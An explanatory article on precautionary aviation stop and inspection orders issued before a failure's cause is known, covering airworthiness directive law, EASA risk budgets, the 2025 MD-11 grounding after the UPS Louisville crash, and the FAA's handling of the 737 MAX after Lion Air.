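# Precautionary inspection and stop orders issued before the cause of a failure is known

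## What these orders are and when the law allows them

A precautionary order is an instruction to inspect, restrict or stop systems that have not failed, because a similar one has. Aviation regulators issue these orders routinely, and the same decision comes up with phones, oil rigs, vaccines and AI models. The decision is hard because an accident investigation can take a year or more, while other aircraft of the same model are due to fly the next day. Someone has to decide what to do about those aircraft before the cause of the failure is known.

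The choices on that first day run from mild to drastic. A regulator or operator can wait for the investigators, or warn users and let them decide what to do. It can issue an inspection order with a deadline, which lets the fleet (all the systems in use that an order could cover) keep working in the meantime, or it can require the inspection before anyone uses the system again. It can restrict use, such as by barring certain routes or loads. For software, it can order a rollback, which is a return to an earlier version it believes is safe. It can also issue a stop order, called a grounding for aircraft, which forbids use until someone meets a stated condition.

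An order to inspect an aircraft before further use has much the same immediate effect as a stop order, because the aircraft can't fly until it is inspected. If an approved inspection exists, each operator can book it and return to flying, but otherwise the whole fleet stays grounded until engineers devise one, as happened to the MD-11 cargo aircraft in 2025. In its plain-language guide *What are Airworthiness Directives?*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls grounding extremely rare and says it is used when no quick corrective measure is available.

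### Outcome, failure mechanism and root cause

Suppose a hire shop rents out forty ladders of one make, and a rung breaks under a customer. The broken rung is the outcome. The failure mechanism is the physical process by which it broke, which might be a crack that grew from a rivet hole. The root cause is the reason the crack was there, perhaps a worn drill at the factory or a yearly check that the shop skipped. On the afternoon of the accident the owner knows only the outcome, but that is enough reason to stop renting out the other thirty-nine ladders.

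She can act before she knows the cause, but she cannot yet be selective. If she knew the mechanism, she could keep renting out ladders with sound rivet holes. The root cause might change her list altogether, because a worn drill would make one production batch suspect, while a skipped check would make every ladder in the shop suspect, whatever its make. So the cause matters a good deal to the scope of an order (the set of systems it covers) and to how the order ends. Until she knows it, she relies on a shared feature, something the broken ladder has in common with the rest. Here that is the make, which may turn out to be the wrong feature.

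### The legal test for an airworthiness directive

Aviation law also allows orders before the cause of a failure is known. An airworthiness directive is a legally binding order from an aviation regulator to the operators of an aircraft, engine or part with an unsafe condition, a state of the product that can cause serious harm. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issues one when it makes two findings, neither of which requires a known cause. It must find that the product has an unsafe condition, and that others built to the same type design (the approved design that a manufacturer follows for every example of a model) are likely to have the condition already or to develop it later. These requirements are in section 39.5 of Title 14 of the federal regulations, whose current text is in the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*.

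After a single failure, the second finding, that the unsafe condition is likely to appear on other aircraft, is usually the harder one to make. A wing on the seabed is enough to show that something was unsafe about one aircraft. Whether other wings will fail has to be predicted, and without a known cause the prediction rests almost entirely on the feature the aircraft share. This finding also limits when a directive can be used. In the draft of its *Airworthiness Directives Manual*, which is to replace a 2010 edition, the FAA tells its staff to use some other means when a condition exists on one aircraft and is unlikely to appear on others.

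A directive can require inspections, limit how operators use the product, or prescribe repairs. An operator who ignores it breaks the law again with each flight. Anyone may propose an alternative method of compliance, which is another way to address the unsafe condition that provides an acceptable level of safety, and may use it once the responsible FAA manager approves. Operators can also usually get permission to fly an aircraft to a place where mechanics can do the work, unless the FAA decides that the flight would be unsafe.

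The European rule, 21.A.3B, is similar to the American one. Under the text in EASA's *21.A.1 Scope*, the agency must issue a directive when it determines that an unsafe condition exists in an aircraft "as a result of a deficiency" and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft. The word "deficiency" ties the danger to the aircraft or something installed on it, but EASA need not know how the deficiency arose. The rule also requires the company that holds the design approval to propose the corrective action or inspection for EASA to approve. Unlike Part 39, it defines an unsafe condition. Among other things, the definition covers factual evidence that a fatal event may occur, unless someone shows that its probability is within the certified limit. The evidence can come from service experience, analysis or tests, so an accident is one kind among several. EASA's directives bind operators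 directly in all its member states, and EASA's *Airworthiness Directives* cites the agency's legal duty to react to a safety problem "without undue delay".

### Emergency directives and the "good cause" exception

In US law a directive is a regulation. The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on federal rulemaking, ordinarily requires an agency to publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before it issues the final rule. An agency may skip those steps if it finds "good cause". For a dangerous aircraft, this nearly always means that the steps are what the statute calls "impracticable", because the delay would put people at risk.

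Under the FAA's internal guidance, staff should use the good-cause exception "reluctantly". They must explain the urgency in the published text and set operators a deadline that matches it. They may not shorten a deadline artificially to qualify, or claim good cause because the agency was slow or short-staffed. Without these limits, the agency could argue in a circle that an order is too urgent for public comment because it demands action before the next flight, and that it demands action before the next flight because it is urgent. A court can overturn a directive if it finds the agency's reasoning arbitrary.

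Even when the FAA skips public comment, a rule normally binds the public only after it appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In the most urgent cases, the FAA sends an emergency directive straight to the owners and operators it knows of. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directives* explains that such an order binds only the people who actually receive it, not those who merely hear about it. The FAA then publishes an identical version, normally within 30 days, which extends the order to everyone else. The manual requires identical wording because two versions would give two groups of operators different instructions for the same danger.

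Emergency directives are also usually meant to be temporary. The FAA often labels them interim action, meaning that it expects to replace the order once it learns more. One reason is that if inspections cannot wait for public comment but a permanent modification can, the law generally requires the agency to put the modification through the ordinary procedure rather than include it in the emergency order. The other reason is that the FAA expects to issue some orders before it knows the cause, and the manual has standard wording for this. One template states that inspection reports from operators will give the agency better insight into the "nature, cause, and extent of the cracking".

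### Three directives at three levels of knowledge

Precautionary orders, in aviation or elsewhere, can be compared by asking what the issuer knew at the time, what the shared feature was, what the order required, what condition would end it (the exit criterion), and what resulted. Three FAA directives issued under the same legal test show how much the answers can vary.

The FAA knew least in the case of the Mallard, a twin-engine seaplane. On 19 December 2005, a Mallard lost its right wing during takeoff near Miami Beach and fell into the water. Eleven days later, the agency sent an emergency directive to every known US owner and operator of the model. In the published version, *Airworthiness Directives; Frakes Aviation (Gulfstream American) Model G-73 (Mallard) Series Airplanes* (2006), the FAA said that accident investigators had not yet determined the cause. Early in the investigation,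 they had found fatigue cracking in a wing spar (a main beam of the wing), cracks in the skin and a broken stiffener. The aircraft dated from 1947, had flown more than 31,000 hours, and worked in salt water. Any of those facts might have distinguished the dangerous aircraft from the rest, but the FAA did not try to choose among them. The directive covered every Mallard, including those with newer turbine engines.

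Before the next flight, owners had to examine a stretch of both wings closely by eye, strip off any old repair to see the metal beneath it, remove sealant from inside the wing, and repair any cracks or corrosion they found. They also had to report the results to the FAA, even if they found no damage. The order was partly a way to gather evidence for the investigation, since knowing which aircraft crack and which do not helps narrow down the cause. Meanwhile, the company responsible for the design was developing a more sensitive inspection, which it expected to have ready within 45 days. The FAA planned to replace the order with one requiring that inspection, and owners who did not need to fly could wait until then.

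The FAA had much more information to start from with the Pratt & Whitney PW4000 engine. On 20 February 2021, a fan blade broke in the right-hand engine of a United Airlines Boeing 777 leaving Denver for Honolulu. The engine caught fire and shed its inlet and outer casing, and the crew returned safely to Denver. Investigators initially observed that one blade had fractured near its root and the blade next to it about halfway along, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *FAA issues emergency airworthiness directive for PW4000-112 engines*. AIN's *FAA Issues Emergency AD To Inspect PW4000-112 Fan Blades* (2021) reports that they had also found signs of metal fatigue. Within three days, the FAA knew which part had failed and had a good idea how.

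A test was also already available. The blades are hollow and can crack on the inside, out of sight, but thermal acoustic imaging can find these cracks. A 2019 directive already required repeated inspections of some of these blades by that method. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2021-05-51* (2021), "effective upon receipt", required the same inspection before further flight and the removal of any blade that failed it. Each operator could therefore meet the condition for flying again one engine at a time. The accident had mainly cast doubt on how often to inspect. In a statement the same evening, the FAA (2021) gave the previous interval as 6,500 flights and said that it might set a new one as results came in. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Division Turbofan Engines* (2022) records that a new directive replaced both the emergency order and the 2019 directive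 in March 2022.

Cost estimates in FAA directives are a poor measure of what it costs to keep aircraft on the ground, because the FAA tells its staff to count only labor and parts and to leave out what operators lose through disrupted maintenance schedules. *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Division Turbofan Engines* (2021), the Federal Register version of the emergency order, put the total labor cost at only $194,480, based on 22 hours for each of 104 engines on US aircraft, plus $125,000 for any replacement blade.

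No accident or emergency prompted the third directive, which the FAA published on 6 August 2026. Mechanics had found cracks in the bear strap, a metal sheet that reinforces the fuselage around a door, on older Boeing 737s. Boeing sent out inspection instructions for those aircraft in 2019, and the FAA made the checks compulsory in 2021. The new order extends inspections to 471 US-registered aircraft of the newer 737 MAX family. The Associated Press article *FAA orders crack inspections for hundreds of Boeing 737 Max jets* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that no one had found such a crack in the MAX models concerned. The FAA argued that the MAX was susceptible to the same cracking because it had "a similar design and build process". The FAA could rely almost entirely on this similarity because engineers already understood the cracking mechanism.

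That understanding gave the FAA more time. It proposed the rule in November 2025, took comments, and set it to take effect on 10 September 2026. The first step is a visual check for existing repairs, at an estimated $85 per aircraft, followed by repeated inspections for cracks. In its comments, the Foundation for Aviation Safety asked why, if a crack is serious enough to ground an aircraft once found, the FAA would allow so long before anyone looks. In the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026), the agency replied that the schedule gives inspectors several chances to catch a crack before it reaches a critical length. It could give that answer only because it had findings and analysis from the older 737s, and no one could have given it for the Mallard. The foundation also asked about the root cause. The FAA answered that the directive deals with the unsafe condition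 on aircraft already in service, while Boeing is changing its manufacturing process to deal with the root cause on new ones.

### Stopping safe aircraft and flying unsafe ones

A precautionary order can stop safe systems or leave unsafe ones in use. Acting sooner and more widely makes the second error less likely but the first more likely. EASA's guidance is unusual in quantifying this trade-off. It counts providing air services as part of the agency's duty to the public, so officials following it should weigh the penalties of a grounding as well as the danger of continued flight.

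The calculation treats risk as a budget. For large aircraft the target is no more than one catastrophe from airworthiness causes in ten million flying hours. Over a typical life of 60,000 hours that gives each aircraft a 0.6% chance of such a catastrophe. The guidance reserves a quarter of this for unforeseen defects and assumes ten of them in a lifetime, which leaves each defect an allowance of 0.015%. Divide the allowance by the hourly risk that the defect adds, and the result is the average time operators have to fix it:

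| Estimated catastrophes per flying hour due to the defect | Average time to correct it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 25 million | 3,750 hours, or 15 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 hours, or 6 months |
| 1 in 2 million | 300 hours, or 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 150 hours, or 3 weeks |
| More than 1 in 500,000 | Grounding, with special permission for empty flights home |

The expected probability of a catastrophe across the whole fleet while repairs are under way must also not exceed 10%. Fleets of more than about 670 aircraft would reach that cap before the times in the table run out, so they must be repaired sooner. EASA presents the times as a theoretical maximum and a starting point for judgement, and does not want them used as an excuse for delay.

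The hourly risk in the first column is the weak point, because nobody can estimate it well on the day after a failure. The estimate depends on which aircraft share the defect. When officials do not know which ones do, EASA lets them average the risk over the whole fleet, excluding any aircraft they know to be sound. Suppose a fleet has flown a million hours and lost one aircraft. The average risk is one in a million per hour, and operators have three weeks to act. But if only the oldest tenth of the fleet has the defect, and those aircraft have flown a tenth of the hours, their risk is one in 100,000 per hour, five times the level at which the guidance calls for a grounding. The other aircraft face no risk from the defect. Until investigators discover this, a three-week deadline for the whole fleet lets the defective aircraft keep flying when they should be grounded and subjects the others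 to an order they do not need.

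## The 2025 grounding of the MD-11 cargo aircraft

On the afternoon of 4 November 2025, UPS Flight 2976 took off from Louisville, Kentucky, for Honolulu. As the nose lifted, the left engine broke away together with its pylon, the structure that attaches the engine to the wing. The aircraft, an MD-11 freighter, rose about 30 feet, hit a warehouse roof beyond the runway and came down among industrial buildings. The crash killed fifteen people: the three pilots and twelve people on the ground, one of whom died 51 days later (Homendy, 2026, *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976*). Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates aviation accidents.

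Airport cameras had filmed the engine coming off, but nobody yet knew why it had come off. On Friday 7 November Boeing, which had taken over the model when it merged with McDonnell Douglas, advised operators to stop flying it. *UPS, FedEx ground planes after Louisville crash* (Hubenko, 2025) reports that the two carriers parked more than 50 aircraft between them that evening. The FAA followed on Saturday with emergency directive 2025-23-51, which covered all 109 MD-11s on the US register. Many of those were probably already in storage, since ch-aviation counts 26 in operation at UPS, 29 grounded at FedEx and 14 in the fleet of Western Global Airlines.

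The two big carriers, UPS and FedEx, had already stopped flying their MD-11s, so the directive had little effect on flights that weekend. But it bound every other US operator, and UPS and FedEx could no longer decide for themselves when to resume. Broderick (2025) pointed out in *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues* that the directive also gave investigators time to establish what might be wrong without the risk of a second accident.

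Six days later, on 14 November, the FAA replaced the order with directive 2025-23-53. The new directive also covered the DC-10, from which McDonnell Douglas had developed the MD-11, along with the MD-10 (a DC-10 with a modernised cockpit) and the KC-10 military tanker. This raised the total to 167 US-registered aircraft. The FAA cited no damage on any DC-10 and gave only one reason for the extension, that the engine-pylon structures of these models are "similar in design".

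Unlike in the 737 MAX order of 2026, the FAA did not yet know the failure mechanism, so it had to treat the whole pylon structure as the shared feature. It could apply the order this broadly because few of the added aircraft were flying. ch-aviation listed only seven active DC-10s in the United States. Four belonged to the firefighting company 10 Tanker, two to the refuelling company Omega and one to the eye-care charity Orbis.

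### An inspection order with no inspection

Both directives are written as inspection orders. Each forbids further flight until someone has inspected the aircraft and made any necessary repairs "using a method approved by" the manager of the FAA's Continued Operational Safety Branch. But no such method existed on the day the FAA issued the first directive. The text doesn't specify which part of the aircraft to inspect, although a subject code places the problem in the engine housings and pylons.

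On 9 November, operators therefore had no defined inspection to carry out. In the Mallard and PW4000 directives, the FAA had specified what to examine and how. For the MD-11, engineers first had to find out what had broken and design a check to detect it, and then the FAA had to accept the check. Until then, the inspection order worked as a stop order. In late November, Air Data News (2025) reported that regulators still had not defined the required work and that the grounding would probably last into 2026.

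Nobody had yet designed the inspection, so the FAA had little basis for estimating its cost, and it wrote in both orders that it had "no definitive data" for doing so. For the same reason, it called both orders interim action and withdrew the usual permission to fly an aircraft empty to a repair base, unless the same branch approved the flight. That permission normally rests on a judgement that the aircraft can make one more takeoff despite the defect, and the Louisville engine had come off during a takeoff.

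The aircraft could therefore fly again only after one FAA office approved a method that had not yet been written. The practical advantage was that the FAA could approve a method under the existing directive without first writing a new rule. But the airlines struggled to plan because they could not work out how long the grounding would last. According to FreightWaves, the FAA said nothing publicly about the next steps even as FedEx prepared to resume MD-11 flights in the spring.

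### What investigators found

Each MD-11 wing pylon has two lugs at its rear. The lugs are thick pieces of metal, bolted together, with a hole through each. The holes hold a spherical bearing, a steel ball inside a steel ring called the race. A bolt through the ball attaches the lugs to a fitting on the wing.

Both lugs on the left pylon had broken. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, released later in November, described fatigue cracks and areas of overload failure in each lug. It also recorded that the bearing's race had split into two rings. In January 2026, the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* added that fatigue cracks had started all the way round a groove on the race's inner surface and accounted for about 75% of the fracture.

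By the time of the NTSB's public hearing on 19 and 20 May, investigators could describe the failure mechanism in full, which Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) sets out. Cracks began in the lubricant groove and broke the race. This changed how the load fell on the two lugs, which then cracked. Both lugs failed just after the nose came up, when the tension on them was greatest.

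In a letter to operators in February 2011, Boeing described four earlier failures of these races on three aircraft, all of which had started at the groove. Its engineers judged that a failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition". They recommended a new bearing without the groove for replacements but did not forbid operators to install the old kind.

That judgement rested on an analysis in which one lug would hold the engine if the other broke. There was already evidence against it, because mechanics had found a cracked lug alongside a fractured race in September 2007. Boeing mentioned no lug damage in its 2011 letter or in one from 2008. David Springer, who oversees aircraft maintenance at UPS, told the hearing that the letters made the problem "sound almost benign" (Carrier Management, 2026). UPS read both and decided that it did not need to change its inspections.

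NTSB staff eventually found ten earlier race failures, going back to 2002. Boeing had heard of seven and the FAA of four, and only two were known to both. FAA officials testified that they would not have seen a trend in four reports spread over many years.

The same fragmented record affected the inspection schedule. Mechanics were originally due to inspect the lugs closely with specialised equipment at 19,900 cycles (a cycle is one takeoff and landing). About a decade before the crash, Boeing asked to move this inspection to 29,260 cycles, and the FAA agreed after a month's review, according to Newsday (2026). The Louisville aircraft had flown 21,043 cycles, so under the old schedule mechanics would already have closely inspected the lugs that failed.

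If the reports had been in one place, the FAA could have ordered bearing inspections years earlier, with a deadline and without grounding the aircraft, much like the order for the 737 MAX. After the Louisville crash, the FAA had evidence that the pylon could come off but did not yet have a reliable explanation, and it no longer had time to find one while the aircraft kept flying.

### What the grounded aircraft showed

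After the fleet was grounded, UPS examined its 26 MD-11s and found fractured races on three. Inspectors also found a similar flaw on one DC-10, an older model that the order covered because of its design. These findings are good evidence for the scope of the order, since the dangerous condition was present on other MD-11s and the extension to the DC-10 led to the discovery of a real case.

It is harder to say whether the order prevented a crash, because ten races had broken before without an engine coming off. Counting Louisville, one of eleven known failures had led to a crash. If each of the four damaged aircraft had carried that same risk, the chance of losing at least one would have been roughly a third. This estimate is very rough because the sample is tiny, and any unrecorded fractures would lower it. Still, that is a large risk to accept when the aircraft could be parked for a while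 instead.

At FedEx, by contrast, managers told employees in the spring that technicians had found no bearing or lug problems. Of the sixteen bearings they had removed by then, one had begun to separate but had no cracks. FedEx said that since 2008 it had done some pylon inspection at every heavy maintenance check, about every two years, and had replaced bearings that showed early wear. UPS's programme called for visual inspections of the left pylon's rear mount every six years.

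In hindsight, a narrower order might have let some FedEx aircraft fly sooner. But FedEx's maintenance did not prevent the most recent of the ten earlier failures, which occurred on one of its aircraft in December 2022. Neither Boeing nor the FAA received a report of that failure, so an official who exempted FedEx in November 2025 because of its maintenance record would have relied on an incomplete record.

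### The return to service

Boeing's engineers concluded that the pylon was safe as long as the bearing race did not fracture. They redesigned the bearing with no groove and a thicker ring, which should make it stronger. Under the new procedure, airlines replace the bearing every 4,000 cycles and inspect it every 450, using ultrasound and eddy currents, which are electric currents induced in the metal to reveal cracks at or near its surface. The failures documented between 2002 and 2009 occurred at between 6,058 and 13,650 cycles, so airlines now replace the bearing at about two-thirds of the age of the youngest one that broke in that group.

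The FAA approved the plan in May 2026, six months after the first directive. FedEx flew a test flight on 9 May and resumed commercial flights the next day with two, to Los Angeles and Miami, according to Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*. Air Data News reported that Western Global returned its first aircraft to service on 23 May.

The grounding ended before the NTSB held its hearing and well before it could determine the cause. In July, ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) reported that the final report was expected in late 2026 or early 2027. *A year after UPS plane crash, South End business owners struggle* (Rhoden, 2026) reported that the investigation was still open a year after the crash. The NTSB has yet to rule on the root cause, which may include Boeing's analysis, the reporting failures and the relaxed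 inspection schedule. The FAA could end the grounding without that ruling because knowing the failure mechanism was enough to find a dependable way to keep the race from breaking.

The status of the DC-10 and MD-10 is less clear, because the FAA mentioned only the MD-11 in its May statement. On 20 October 2026 a retired Air Force KC-10, one of the models in the extended directive, flew from Arizona to San Antonio for its new owner, Omega. The directive requires either an approved inspection or special permission for such a flight, and AVweb's *Retired KC-10 Returns to Flight* (2026) does not mention which applied. One flight is not enough to show that the FAA has cleared these models in general. The question may hardly matter for FedEx's ten MD-10s, since they were in storage when the FAA extended the order to them.

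### Six months on the ground

The directive does not mention the grounding's effects on FedEx, which put its costs at up to $175 million. FedEx had to hire other carriers, pay pilots overtime and reposition aircraft during the busiest shipping season. Its MD-11s had carried three million pounds of freight a day, and the Boeing 777 was the only other aircraft in its fleet that could hold as much as an MD-11.

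The restriction on repair flights added to the work. FedEx's 29 aircraft were parked at 16 locations, including Singapore, Tokyo and Anchorage. The company did not expect to be allowed to fly them home, so it planned to send technicians to remove the pylons on site, ship the pylons to Memphis or Indianapolis for new bearings, and ship them back. One FedEx manager said the risk of a single flight after an inspection was low, but that repairing the aircraft where they were parked was the better policy.

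In early 2026, UPS retired all 26 of its MD-11s, about 9% of its fleet according to WTOP (2026), before the FAA had approved a repair. Some experts had thought a repair might cost more than such old aircraft were worth. It turned out to be a new bearing and more frequent inspections. UPS might have retired the aircraft anyway, but it had to decide without knowing what ending the grounding would require or when it would happen. FedEx waited and plans to fly its MD-11s until 2032.

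Morgan McGarvey, the congressman whose district includes Louisville, wanted the grounding to be permanent. In a letter to the FAA on 24 April, McGarvey (2026) cited at least ten MD-11s destroyed in accidents since 1990, a tendency to instability on landing and the highest loss rate of any wide-body airliner still flying in the United States. He argued that this record met the legal test for a directive and would also justify revoking the model's design approval. But most of that record has nothing to do with the engine mount. If the MD-11 is too hard to land, that is a separate unsafe condition, which the FAA would need to establish on its own evidence. Keeping the November order in force for that reason would have left operators with no way to comply, because inspecting the bearings would not make the aircraft easier to land.

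By contrast, Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator for both the FAA and the NTSB, was surprised that the MD-11's return to service took so long, given how quickly investigators had identified the likely problem. He was confident that the repair would work. The timetable partly supports him. The NTSB reported the cracked lugs and the broken race in November, and in January it traced the break in the race to fatigue at the groove. FedEx engineers had developed new ultrasonic probes for the bearings by the end of November. The FAA could perhaps have approved a short period of flying between close inspections while Boeing finished the permanent repair.

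To set a safe interval between inspections, engineers must know how fast a crack grows and how much load the remaining metal can carry. In 2007, Boeing told the FAA that cracks in the lugs would show "practically no growth" and that one lug would hold without the other. The Louisville crash showed that this was wrong. Boeing needed a new analysis, and the FAA had good reason to examine it more carefully than the last one. That work took up some of the six months, and it would have taken time however early the investigators found the cracks.

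### The DC-10 grounding of 1979

The Louisville accident closely resembled the crash of American Airlines Flight 191, a DC-10, in Chicago on 25 May 1979. The aircraft's left engine and pylon tore away as the nose came up during takeoff. It climbed to about 325 feet, rolled past 90 degrees and crashed, killing all 271 people on board and two on the ground. A worldwide grounding of 274 DC-10s followed.

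The NTSB determined that maintenance workers had damaged the DC-10 that crashed in 1979 by improperly using a forklift to reattach its engine. The DC-10 returned to service because the investigation found that no fatal design flaw had caused the crash. The most relevant shared feature was therefore how mechanics had handled the engine, but the grounding covered aircraft by model. It stopped aircraft that might have had similar damage as well as those whose mechanics had never used the method.

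Anyone who remembered the 1979 Chicago crash had reason to suspect maintenance again in November 2025. If the FAA had acted on that suspicion alone, it might have limited the order to aircraft whose engines had recently been removed, and missed those with bearing races that were cracking from ordinary use. Its order covered every aircraft with a similar pylon, so the FAA did not have to decide whether handling damage or bearing fatigue was the cause. Sound aircraft also stayed on the ground until engineers could tell them from the others.

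The two accidents also involved the same part, a spherical bearing. Guzzetti told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that American had removed the Chicago aircraft's engine to inspect that bearing. In 1980, he said, McDonnell Douglas issued a bulletin classifying failure of the bearing's race as a safety-of-flight condition. Boeing, which inherited the design, told operators in 2011 that such a failure was not a safety-of-flight condition.

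## The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

When the FAA grounded the MD-11 in 2025, it knew that an engine had come off but almost nothing about why. In 2018, it knew much more about a defect in the Boeing 737 MAX but let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash. A second 737 MAX crashed four months later.

The first crash, of Lion Air Flight 610 near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killed all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators soon reported false readings from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls, or loses lift. Boeing had given the MAX software called MCAS, which responded to a steep angle by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so one false reading could activate it. On the Lion Air flight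 it activated more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it.

### The directive of November 2018

In its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018), sent to MAX operators on 7 November, the FAA warned that a false reading from one sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and end in "possible impact with terrain". Nine days after the crash, the FAA had thus identified an unsafe condition and most of the failure mechanism. The feature that linked the crashed aircraft to the rest of the fleet was also unusually reliable, because every MAX had MCAS, whereas cracks vary from one aircraft to the next.

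The order required operators only to revise the flight manual. Crews who saw the stabiliser moving by itself, along with any of nine listed signs, were to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser and switch off its electric controls. The order did not require any inspection or change to the aircraft, so the FAA was relying on pilots to stop a known defect from causing a crash.

The FAA's directive did not tell pilots the name of the software, MCAS. The US House Transportation Committee, which investigated both crashes, found that the FAA had deleted a mention of MCAS from a draft. The FAA explained that an unfamiliar name, absent from the pilots' manuals, might confuse a crew in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the omission left pilots without a proper understanding of what the aircraft was doing. She also objected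 that the directive required no training, and that the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, and most MAX pilots learned only then that it existed.

The Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) later found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. The agency also lacked good evidence of how quickly a crew would react. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed a response time of four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had ever told the agency about the test.

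### How the FAA estimates the risk of another crash

In December 2018 the FAA estimated how dangerous the fleet would be with the directive in force. Its method for large aircraft is called TARAM, and a draft revision of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* sets it out. An analyst first defines the condition under study, here a sensor that reads too high, and the unsafe outcome it can lead to, here a crash. The next step is to work out how many hours the affected aircraft will fly in the rest of their lives, from the number of aircraft, their yearly use and the years remaining. The analyst then estimates how often the condition occurs per flying hour and how often it leads to the unsafe outcome. For a part that fails at a constant rate, the formula in the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) amounts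 to this:

expected fatal accidents = fleet hours remaining × failures per hour × probability that a failure causes a fatal accident

Multiplying the expected number of accidents by the deaths per accident gives the fleet risk in lives. For parts that wear out, like the MD-11's bearings, analysts use each aircraft's chance of failure as it ages instead of a constant rate. They also calculate the risk per flying hour to a single person on board, since a small fleet can have a low total risk even when each flight is dangerous.

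The FAA compares these results with guideline values at two stages. The first comparison uses the risk over the rest of the fleet's life with no compulsory fix, and helps managers decide whether they have a safety issue. The second uses the risk that builds up before a fix is in place, which lets the FAA calculate how many days the fleet may fly before the total reaches the limit.

According to NBC San Diego, an FAA engineer estimated in March 2019, after the second crash, that the risk of another MAX crash was more than 13 times what the guidelines allow, and an FAA official said the analysis suggested a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. If both figures came from the same calculation, the guidelines' limit is roughly a 2% chance of a fatal accident somewhere in the fleet.

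### The months until the fix

The FAA completed its MAX analysis on 3 December 2018. It assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a life of 30 years and that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA expected the other 99 to respond successfully within 10 seconds. The FAA projected that, even with the directive in force, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over its life if nobody fixed the software.

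The House committee described this as one fatal crash every two years. That average is fair but misleading for the first few months, because fewer than a tenth of the 4,800 aircraft were flying by then. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so the decision in December concerned only the next seven months.

If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years (one aircraft flying for one year). The fleet had 387 aircraft by March 2019. At that size, it would fly about 226 aircraft-years in seven months, giving 0.024 expected crashes, or about a 1 in 40 chance of a crash. This is close to the apparent guideline, so the FAA had a defensible case for waiting, given its own assumptions.

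The case depended on the pilots. Because the formula is a product, a tenfold error in one term makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten:

| Crews who fail to respond properly | Expected crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash by July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 21% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 69% |

A cruder estimate of the risk, with no assumption about pilots, would have been much higher. The MAX entered service in May 2017, and about 240 were flying when the Lion Air aircraft crashed. If the fleet grew steadily, it had flown about 170 aircraft-years by then, or roughly 500,000 hours at the 250 hours a month implied by EASA's table of repair times. At one crash in 500,000 hours, aircraft should be grounded under that table. The FAA's estimate was one crash in 29 million hours, a rate at which the table would have allowed more than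 15 months to fix the defect.

One crash is too little data for a reliable rate, and the FAA could reasonably expect later crews to do better than the Lion Air crew, who had flown without the directive. But it needed evidence to expect 99 in 100 crews to succeed, and the evidence available elsewhere was discouraging. A 2016 dissertation at the University of North Dakota had concluded that pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities after a startling event. The NTSB later criticised Boeing for ignoring the effect of several alarms going off at once. The National Academies warned that TARAM results can mislead when analysts do not state how uncertain the inputs are. The table's range, from 2% to 69%, would have been more useful to a decision-maker than the single figure.

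FAA officials gave several reasons for letting the MAX fly. According to Aerospace America, Administrator Steve Dickson, who took office after the events, told Congress that the agency had believed its directive was sufficient. He also testified that the FAA had not known the root cause. But in a later written answer, he said the FAA had known that a false sensor reading triggered MCAS and had already decided to require a design change when it issued the directive. Not knowing the root cause was therefore a weak reason to wait, because the FAA could foresee what would happen if another sensor failed without knowing why Boeing had relied on only one.

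Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, gave the committee a better argument. He said that aircraft designers routinely count on pilots to handle certain failures and that Boeing had begun changing the software right after the first accident. At a meeting with American Airlines pilots in late November, a Boeing official had estimated that the changes would take "maybe six weeks-ish". A short expected wait makes an imperfect safeguard easier to accept, but the risk lasts until the fix actually arrives, and each new delivery adds to it. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes, increasing the fleet by more than half.

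The FAA could have required simulator training as a stronger interim action, but that would have kept many crews off the aircraft for a long time. Even in January 2020, the world had only 34 full-motion MAX simulators, and American Airlines had one for its 4,200 Boeing 737 pilots. In December 2018, the FAA asked Boeing to propose training for the revised MCAS. Boeing suggested that pilots read written material, and the FAA agreed to evaluate that proposal in simulators on 13 March 2019.

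It is also unclear how far up the agency the December estimate went. Engineers presented it to a review board in Seattle, but Bahrami said he was not familiar with its details. The FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had known of it. In February 2019, Bahrami described the Lion Air crash to congressional leaders as a "one-off".

### Three days in March 2019

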